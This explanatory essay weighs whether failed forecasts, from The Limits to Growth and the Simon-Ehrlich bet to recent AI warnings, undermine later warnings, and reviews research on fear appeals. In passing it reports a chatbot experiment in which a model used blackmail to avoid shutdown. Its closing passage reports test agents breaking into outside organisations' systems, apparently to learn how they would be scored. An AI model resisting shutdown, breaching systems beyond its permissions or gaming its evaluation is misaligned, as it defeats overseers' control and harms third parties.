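If known reserves would last s years at constant use, and use grows at rate r, they would last ln(1 + rs)/r years. For gold, that is ln(1 + 0.041 × 11)/0.041, or about 9 years. A critic who quotes only this figure can claim that *The limits to growth* predicted the end of gold by 1981. According to Jancovici's review of the book, people in France often claim that it predicted the end of oil by 2000, because its table put known oil reserves at about 30 years of use.

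These were calculations from stated assumptions, not forecasts, but they were still a poor guide to scarcity. They showed gold running out by about 2001 even with five times the reserves, which did not happen. "Reserves" are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices, so the total grows when companies explore further or prices rise.

Later data fit the book's forecasts better than its reputation suggests, though the comparisons prove less than its admirers claim. Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run well, and better than they matched the runs with extensive new technology or deliberate limits on growth. But in the standard run growth continues until well after 2000. Someone who expected growth to continue forever would have predicted much the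 same data, so the match is little evidence for the standard run over endless growth. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared newer data with four scenarios and found the closest fit to two in which growth stops within about a decade. Only one of these ends in collapse, and the scenario that had fitted best in earlier comparisons was no longer among the closest. Her *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2020), published by the Club of Rome, puts the start of collapse in the original business-as-usual run at around 2030. It is too early to check that date, but the run also shows industrial output falling before then, and by 2025 there was no sign of that fall.

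Critics at the time also argued that the precaution itself would do harm, an objection that doesn't depend on any forecast having failed. The Yale economist Henry Wallich said that limiting growth too soon would mean "consigning billions to permanent poverty", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth*.

### The wager with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, disagreed with Ehrlich and expected shortages to eventually leave materials cheaper than before. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, recycle it, look for new deposits or find a substitute. Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let his opponent choose the materials and the period.

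Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The terms favored Ehrlich's side, which could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

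All five prices fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 without a note. The sum implies a fall of about 58% in the basket's price. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight*, give a fall of 36%, probably because they used annual average prices instead of the September prices.

Simon had some luck. Copper was unusually expensive in 1980 because of strikes in Chile and political trouble in Zaire and Zimbabwe, according to the Independent Institute. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich won most of them. Pooley and Tupy replied with a different measure, dividing each price by a manual worker's hourly pay, and gave most periods to Simon. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) took separate decades and judged each metal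 on its own:

| Study | Periods compared | Prices adjusted for | Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year periods | Inflation | 61% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 periods of 25 years | Inflation | 59% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year periods | Hourly pay | 46% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 73 ten-year periods, leaving out wars | Hourly pay | 30% |
| Our World in Data | Separate decades, metal by metal | Inflation | About half |

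The disagreement is smaller than it seems. The 98 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin would give Ehrlich six or more wins out of ten about 38% of the time. Pooley and Tupy measure how affordable metals are to workers. If a metal's price keeps pace with inflation while wages rise, workers can afford more of it even though it is no less scarce. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as an investment and conclude that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals and amounts carefully.

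The long record still favours Simon's view. Our World in Data found that the prices of the five metals are not much different from what they were in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich had expected growing demand to make metals steadily more expensive.

Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well so far. Ehrlich still thought the prices would rise eventually, but he gave no date, so no later price could prove him wrong. His better excuse was that metal prices had little to do with his main fear, famine.

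### Lists of failed predictions

Kiel and colleagues observe that opponents of environmental regulation often retell the bet as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. They cite a 2009 Washington Post column in which George Will used the bet and old forecasts of global cooling to cast doubt on warnings of global warming. In *The Bet*, a review of the Yale historian Paul Sabin's history of the bet, the climate sceptic Patrick Michaels praised the book's tour of past "environmental doomsaying" but put it in what he called his Cassandra file because Sabin took global warming seriously. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, groups climate change with mineral depletion and pollution as "Malthusian scares" and describes the longer record of such scares as falsified.

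Think tanks have turned this argument into lists. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, published *Wrong Again*, a collection of newspaper cuttings about environmental predictions since 1967. Mark Perry of the American Enterprise Institute published a similar list and gave the experts a score of zero out of 50. Reason used old extinction forecasts to dismiss a warning that Ehrlich endorsed in 2017. It quoted one from 1970 that at least three-quarters of all animal species would be gone by 1995, and another from 1979 that a quarter of all species could be gone by 2000.

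Most of the predictions on these lists were really made, and many were reckless, but the compilers chose them because they had failed. If environmentalists had made 1,000 predictions with specific dates and 950 had come true, a compiler could still fill a list with the 50 failures. The length of a list therefore doesn't show how often environmentalists are wrong. Measuring that would require choosing the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

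The entries are not independent either, since several of the earliest in *Wrong Again* are Ehrlich's. Others are not clearly false alarms, such as the warning that led to the Montreal Protocol and one about acid rain, which declined after power stations cut their sulphur emissions.

### Whether scientists forecast global cooling

The most popular claim on such lists is that scientists in the 1970s predicted a new ice age. If climate scientists had confidently forecast cooling and then switched to warming, people would have some reason to discount their confidence now.

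Some scientists did warn of cooling. The northern hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and researchers knew that smoke and sulphur particles reflect sunlight. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in these particles could lower the world's temperature by as much as 3.5°C, enough to start an ice age if it lasted. Schneider soon concluded that they had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. In 1975 Newsweek ran an article called "The Cooling World", which critics have quoted ever since.

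In 2008, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck tested the claim that scientists had agreed an ice age was coming. They searched for scientific papers published between 1965 and 1979 that addressed the future direction of the climate, and found 71. Seven pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 to neither. The cooling papers received about 12% of the citations.

The survey's results depend on its search terms and on how the surveyors read each paper. In 2016 NoTricksZone, a sceptical website, published a rival list of 285 "cooling" papers, but many of them only reported the cooling since the 1940s or questioned how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, and neither is a forecast of cooling. The survey shows that the false alarm about an ice age came from a minority of scientists and a number of journalists, so it is a poor reason to distrust the majority of scientists, who expected warming and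 were right.

### How far one failure counts against other people

Ehrlich's failure should count most heavily against Ehrlich, and then against anyone who reasons as he did. He projected a trend forwards and assumed that farmers, engineers and parents would hardly respond to it. Some climate forecasts make the same assumption, and his failure is a reason for extra suspicion of them. Examples include estimates of future crop losses that ignore changes in what farmers plant, and scenarios in which the world burns ever more coal however cheap the alternatives become.

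The forecast that carbon dioxide warms the planet depends on how gases absorb heat, not on how people respond to scarcity, and it has its own record. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations and found that ten matched. When they corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions, which are not part of the physics, 14 matched. This record is far better evidence about whether to believe climate models than the price of tungsten is.

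A listener may still reasonably suspect that scientists who warn about the environment tend to exaggerate. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the habit is widespread rather than confined to a few. A forecast like Ehrlich's had perhaps a 90% chance of failing if the habit is widespread, and perhaps a 50% chance if it isn't, since any individual can be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so his suspicion should rise from 50% to 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single notorious failure is some evidence of a widespread habit but not conclusive, and repeating the same example every year adds no further evidence.

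Critics have a better argument about how institutions treated Ehrlich. He won major scientific prizes in 1990, the year he lost the bet, and PNAS published its admiring tribute in 2026. Conservative writers such as Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, seized on the tribute. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, writing on a climate-sceptic website, complained that Ehrlich had only needed to say "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong." If scientists lose no standing when their predictions fail, outsiders have less reason to trust the next prediction. The honours are only partial evidence of this, because Ehrlich had also done respected research on butterflies and on how species evolve together. But the complaint still applies beyond Ehrlich, because it is about how a profession handles error.

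### Whether failed forecasts weaken belief in climate science

Some people on Ehrlich's own side think he harmed their cause. The Conversation's *A long fuse* suggests that *The Population Bomb* may have damaged the population movement. In an interview with Kestenbaum (2014) for the American broadcaster NPR, Sabin wondered whether the bet had helped create a debate between people who predict certain catastrophe and people who think everything will be fine. Both are opinions of people who know the history, not measurements of public belief.

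Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without a catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such failures make later warnings harder to believe, but their count can't test this because they didn't survey anyone's beliefs. It also can't show that these forecasters were worse than others, because people can only count predictions of the end of civilisation that failed.

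Public opinion did shift after a related episode. In late 2009 someone published stolen emails between climate scientists, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. Soon afterwards the UN's climate panel admitted it had been wrong to say Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that the emails had reduced trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and strong individualists. But neither episode was a false alarm, because the emails concerned honesty and the glacier forecast's date was still 25 years away. The country was also in a deep recession, which may have contributed to the fall. By 2021 the share was back to about 72%, despite another decade of lists of failed forecasts.

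A survey would struggle to isolate the effect of failed forecasts, because people who already doubt climate science are the most likely to read about them. An experiment could avoid this by showing some people Ehrlich's predictions, others a failed prediction by a climate scientist, and others a fair sample of successes and failures, then asking all of them about future warming. In the road-salting and seasonal forecast experiments, people judged the same source that had misled them, so those experiments didn't test whether distrust spreads from one source to another. Opponents who quote Ehrlich against climate scientists are relying on that spread.

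## How frightening messages persuade or backfire

A warning can fail as soon as people hear it, before anyone knows whether it is a false alarm. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat to the audience. It usually takes the form "if you don't do this, something terrible will happen to you", according to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*. Sometimes the audience ignores or resents it. Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended.

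Frightening messages persuade people slightly on average, and there is little evidence that they backfire. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction make people more worried about it. But in the few experiments that compared such warnings with other messages about AI, the warnings were the least effective at getting people to act.

### The first experiment

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students a 15-minute lecture on tooth decay. Some heard a mild version, while others saw pictures of diseased mouths and heard that neglect could lead to blindness or cancer. A week later, dental habits had improved among a net 36% of students who heard the mild lecture and a net 8% of those who heard the most frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described: inattention, aggression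 towards the communicator, and avoidance, such as forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

Many later experiments found the reverse, that more fear was more persuasive. One attempt to reconcile the results was the idea that moderate fear works best, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes as an inverted U. This idea fits almost any result, because nobody can say in advance how much fear is moderate.

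### Witte's model, step by step

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed a more testable explanation, the extended parallel process model. Suppose a man receives a letter warning that the old wiring in his house could start a fire. According to the model, he first appraises the threat by judging how bad a fire would be (severity) and how likely his own house is to have one (susceptibility). If either seems low, he throws the letter away and gives the warning no more thought.

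If both seem high, he becomes frightened, and the fear makes him ask whether new wiring would prevent a fire (response efficacy) and whether he could get it done and pay for it (self-efficacy). If he answers yes to both, he deals with the danger by hiring an electrician. Witte calls this danger control. If he can't afford the work, the danger will remain whatever he does, but he can still reduce his fear, which Witte calls fear control. He may stop thinking about the wiring, decide that the risk is nonsense, or conclude that the electrician who wrote the letter is just trying to get business.

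| | He feels able to act | He feels unable to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat seems high** | Danger control: he takes the precaution | Fear control: he avoids, denies or resents the warning |
| **Threat seems low** | He ignores the warning | He ignores the warning |

Witte and her colleagues also turned the model into a questionnaire. People rate the threat and their ability to act, and the researcher subtracts the threat score from the ability score. Someone who scores 4 for ability and 3 for threat has a difference of +1, so they should respond by controlling the danger. If a more frightening letter raises their threat score to 5 and leaves ability at 4, the difference becomes −1, and they should switch to controlling their fear. Subtracting the scores treats a point of threat as equal to a point of ability, which is doubtful. The general prediction is that when people feel unable to act,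 frightening them more should make them less likely to do anything.

This prediction matters for warnings of catastrophe. A smoker can stop smoking, but it is far from obvious what a schoolteacher should do when told that AI might kill everyone.

### Reactance

A message can also provoke resistance without frightening anyone. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they believe they have, they become motivated to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. He expected it to be stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat to it is greater. People can restore the freedom by doing the forbidden thing, valuing it more, or attacking whoever tried to restrict them.

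Mazis and colleagues found an example in 1973, after the county that includes Miami had banned detergents containing phosphates because they polluted water. The ban had not improved the detergents, but women in Miami rated them as more effective than did women in Tampa, where they were still on sale. Brehm's theory predicts this result, though other differences between the two cities could also explain it.

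Dillard and Shen (2005) found a way to measure reactance, which Brehm had thought researchers could only infer from what people did. They gave students messages about flossing and drinking in either gentle or forceful language, and asked whether the message had tried to pressure them or make a decision for them. The students then rated how angry, irritated or annoyed they felt and wrote down what they had been thinking. Coders counted the thoughts that argued against the message. Anger and these thoughts rose together, and treating them as parts of a single reaction fitted the data best. Other questionnaires measure how prone people are to reactance in general, for instance by asking how much they dislike being told what to do.

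Researchers often confuse reactance with fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which reports a trial of stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, describes reactance as the way people control their fear. But the two need different remedies. A frightened person who feels helpless needs something useful to do, while an angry person who feels bullied needs a less domineering message. Someone warning about AI can therefore soften a command like "you must stop using AI", which threatens a freedom, without understating the danger that "AI could kill everyone". But a proposal to ban something people value will annoy them however polite it is.

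### How well fear works on average

Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) carried out the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, covering 27,372 people in 248 independent samples. They compared people who had received a frightening message with people who had received a milder one or none at all. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who received the frightening message has about a 58% chance of being more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group.

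Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfired and found none. Messages that told people what to do and that they could do it had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did not. Fear also worked better when the message recommended a single action, such as having a test, than when it recommended a lasting change of habit.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from much less data. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to act and that measured what people did afterwards, which left six studies. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when people felt able to act, and had no significant effect when they didn't. Telling people how to act changed it by 0.71, but only when the threat was high.

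The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both show that people need to know what to do. They differ on what happens when a message doesn't tell them, but there they rest on different comparisons. Some readers of a message that doesn't explain how to stop smoking already know that they can throw away the packet. In Peters and colleagues' six studies, the experimenters made some people's ability to act seem low, which is a fairer test of Witte's prediction. But six studies are too few to settle whether frightening people who feel unable to act does harm or has no effect.

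Most experiments ask what people think or intend, but Peters and colleagues were right to insist on measuring behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one of the 54 measured whether people were vaccinated, and there, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Similarly, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments from 1990 to 2011, found that the messages frightened drivers but did not significantly change how they drove. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have already done, so fear need not lead to any particular action.

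Researchers have argued about fear appeals since at least 1969, when Higbee published a review, and a recent restatement of the case against fear by Kok and colleagues drew seven published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a fear appeal. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* includes any message about losses, and cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of prevention did better than messages about losses. But a message can describe a loss without frightening anyone, as "you'll miss the benefits of flossing" does, so those studies are weak evidence about fear.

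A frightening message can also push some people away from the warner even when its average effect is positive. If it moves six people in ten towards him by one point and the other four away by half a point, the average change is +0.4. So although Tannenbaum and colleagues found that no *type* of fear appeal backfired, a minority of any audience may still show a boomerang effect. A warner may have reason to worry about that minority if it is influential.

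### Dire messages about climate change

Most fear appeals concern dangers that people can avoid individually, such as lung cancer. Climate change is a better comparison for AI because no individual can prevent it. A message about such a danger can change whether people believe in it, how much they worry, which policies they support and what they will do themselves, but often one of these changes without the others.

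The best-known evidence for a boomerang effect concerns belief in climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire climate messages conflict with the belief that the world is just and people get what they deserve. Climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it, so someone attached to that belief may find it easier to doubt the science. Feinberg and Willer measured the just-world beliefs of 97 Berkeley students, then gave each student one of two articles about global warming. The articles began with the same facts, but one ended with catastrophe and the other with possible solutions. Students who read about solutions became less sceptical. Of those who read about catastrophe, the strongest believers in a just world became more sceptical.

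In a second experiment, 45 volunteers rearranged words into sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched alarming videos about climate change. Those prompted to think of the world as just were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The samples were very small, and everyone in the second experiment saw the alarming videos, so that experiment can't show what effect the videos had. In the first, the hopeful article also told students that something could be done, so the difference between the articles' effects might have come from efficacy, as Witte's model would predict, rather than from just-world beliefs. Hopeful messages also have risks. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that optimistic news about progress on carbon emissions left people less worried and less motivated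 to reduce emissions than pessimistic news did.

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared 11 short interventions with a control group on four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and an effortful task. In the task, people searched pages of numbers for particular digits, and each completed page paid for a real tree. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in a deliberately gloomy style.

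The gloomy message increased sharing by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But people who read it completed less of the tree-planting task than the control group, which may partly reflect boredom, since the control group had less climate material to get through before the task. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting. Other interventions did best on belief and policy support, where the largest gains were only 2% to 3%. Whether the gloomy message seemed to work or backfire therefore depended on the outcome measured.

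Later work on climate advocacy again suggests that a sense of efficacy matters. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 interventions on Americans' willingness to take public, political and financial action. The most consistently effective intervention stressed that people can achieve something together and that taking part feels good.

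### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI safety advocates often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this complaint and the reply that people can worry about both at once.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than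 about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

That is good evidence against the idea that one worry displaces another in a reader's mind, at least during a survey. It doesn't test whether journalists, funders or legislators spend their limited time on the more dramatic danger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and contrasts the finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI leave documented harms less visible. The finding and their argument could both be right, since the first is about individuals and the second is about institutions.

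### Which AI warnings move people to act

Worry does little for a campaign unless people act on it. The British research group Social Change Lab pointed out in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal to fund message experiments, that most people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and want it regulated, yet few join campaigns or demonstrations.

In March 2026 the group ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments about AI, covering harms that ranged from environmental damage and surveillance to extinction, and measured willingness to act. Environmental damage ranked first and extinction last, according to the group's account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Jobs, the harm people most often mention unprompted, ranked much lower than the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*,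 an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

An earlier study gave a similar result for extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

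Extinction did worst in both tests, which is reasonable evidence that it is a poor recruiting message for the general public, but not that it backfires. An argument could come last among 11 and still make people somewhat more willing to act than if they had read nothing. The scores also make the ranking look more precise than it is. A score of 100 can't mean that everyone was willing to act, so it must be relative to the other arguments. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With a quarter of people signing the petition, two equally persuasive arguments could easily differ by six percentage points by chance.

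Social Change Lab has also received support from Climate Emergency Fund, which has an interest in the result because it funds groups fighting data centres. The article that announced the findings urges other foundations to pay for such campaigns. Preregistration limits how far the funder's interest could have influenced the analysis, and Trippenbach and colleagues also found extinction to be the weakest message, but the finding that the environment ranked first needs an independent test.

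The reason the extinction argument did poorly is less certain than the result itself. The LessWrong essay summarises three explanations from Trippenbach and colleagues: people push away thoughts of their own death; they find rapid, accelerating change hard to imagine; and a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and gives the reader no part to play. The last explanation is close to Witte's account of what happens when people feel unable to act. It would also explain why the environmental argument did well, since residents can object to a data centre's planning application. But neither test appears to have varied how able people felt to act. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving half the readers of each argument a specific and credible thing to do. If the extinction argument does poorly because readers feel unable to act, the addition should help it most.

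Of the emotions measured in the Social Change Lab trial, including fear, only anger predicted action. This seems to conflict with research on reactance, which treats anger as a sign that a message is failing, but the anger may have different targets. A reader who is angry with a technology company may sign a petition against it, while one who is angry with the campaigner probably won't. Asking people only how angry they feel can't distinguish the two. The trial also assigned people to arguments, not to emotions, so those who already disliked technology companies may have been both angrier and readier to sign. A campaign that sets out to make people angry might therefore gain less than the correlation suggests.

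People can also be very concerned about an issue without acting on it. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research. The Network infers that this is the issue most likely to produce protests. The trial's results for jobs are a reason to doubt that inference.

### Attention and audience

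Campaigners often judge a warning by how many people watch it, but views and shares don't show whether people believed the warning or acted on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The gloomy climate message was also the one people shared most.

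The LessWrong essay cites a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings about it became more common. A boomerang effect could explain a drop like this, but so could people getting used to chatbots over those two years, or a change in the poll's question or sample. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which randomly assigned who saw the warnings, the warnings raised concern.

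The essay also contrasts a London protest against extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to the protesters, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day.

Extinction warnings may work better on people who can act on them. The same essay reports that ControlAI, a British campaign group with three staff working on the effort, used the extinction argument to get more than a hundred members of parliament, from several parties, to publicly support AI safety measures. A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone can ask a question in parliament, sign a statement or vote for a bill, so Witte's model would predict less denial from legislators than from the schoolteacher. But nobody randomly assigned legislators to hear a different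 argument, and some may already have agreed with ControlAI.

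## Which AI warnings have failed, come true or not yet fallen due

Few of the best-known AI warnings came with both a probability and a date, so it is hard to check whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf. A few early forecasts plainly failed, and some later warnings have partly come true. Most of the others had no deadline or have not reached it. Critics also quote warnings from AI companies or headline writers, but these are poor evidence about the advocates.

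### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The company published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It was worried about fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, not a catastrophe. It gave no probability or deadline for these harms and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

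The next day the Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), but OpenAI's announcement did not contain the words "too dangerous". IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* later called the media reaction overblown and noted that other critics accused OpenAI of promoting itself.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. It wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the August version could change this plan. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have named such a condition before the 1976 vaccinations. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists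 could train GPT-2 to write propaganda.

The restriction on GPT-2 probably doesn't explain why so little happened. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, and other developers had released larger ones by November. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, but if propagandists had found GPT-2 very useful, some sign of their using it would probably have appeared.

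People did misuse its successor, GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from doing so. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of the model's output to prevent long fake articles. The limit made little difference, and much of the misuse took forms the company had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

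The fear of abuse partly came true, but the fear of mass propaganda has so far found little support. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI judged that the reach of AI-written material depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted it than on the use of AI. One operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it has an interest in finding that they achieve little.

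### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the US Senate a more specific warning on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge needed to cause harm with biology. Models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that AI would by then be able to supply "all the missing pieces" if appropriate guardrails were not in place.

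The deadline therefore fell between July 2025 and July 2026. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported his fear that this could happen "in as little as two years". Its account of his warning gave only the earlier date and left out the guardrails.

The absence of a known attack doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because he was forecasting what unprotected models would be able to do, and by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards against biological misuse. A fairer test is to measure how much the models could help people carry out such an attack.

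Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

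The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not supply everything a novice lacked, so the earlier end of Amodei's forecast failed for novices. It provides no evidence about 2026 models or trained scientists. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a published report on the models' tests, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This falls short of "all the missing pieces" in Amodei's forecast, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

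Even if Amodei's warning clearly failed, he would lose little credibility, because he said only that the risk was "substantial", which could mean 25% or 80%. If he meant 25% and a sceptic would have said 5%, the failure would multiply the odds that he was right by 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. If he meant 80%, it would multiply them by 0.21.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of panic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their systems before other developers had similar models.

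Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* that Anthropic had made its test easier by switching off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program. He added that models anyone could download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, likewise saw steady progress in Mythos's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, which was 83.1%, up from 66.6% for an earlier Anthropic model. But those scores also mean that the share of tasks failed had roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

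Marcus's point about downloadable models is weaker than it sounds. In the comparison behind it, the testers gave the smaller models selected pieces of code known to contain flaws, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a whole operating system. They also did not report how often the models raised false alarms about code without flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Completing the attack matters more to an attacker than the average number of steps, though a sceptic could call the six-step gain incremental. AISI also pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test did not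 show whether Mythos could break into a well-protected one. This limitation supports Marcus's first objection.

When Marcus complained of misplaced panic in May, he was criticising a graph by METR, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary of his post. METR is a non-profit group that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete half the time. He considered 50% too low a standard and software too narrow a field to show general intelligence. These are reasonable objections to using the graph to predict when AI will reach human level, but they don't affect AISI's finding about hacking.

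In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus treated Mythos as further evidence that governments should regulate AI, and warned that time was running out. Anthropic's claim about what the model could do has held up reasonably well. The company's warning about the harm that would follow when such models spread had no deadline, so nobody can count it as a false alarm yet.

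### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. METR investigated the OpenAI case and reported that hundreds of agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

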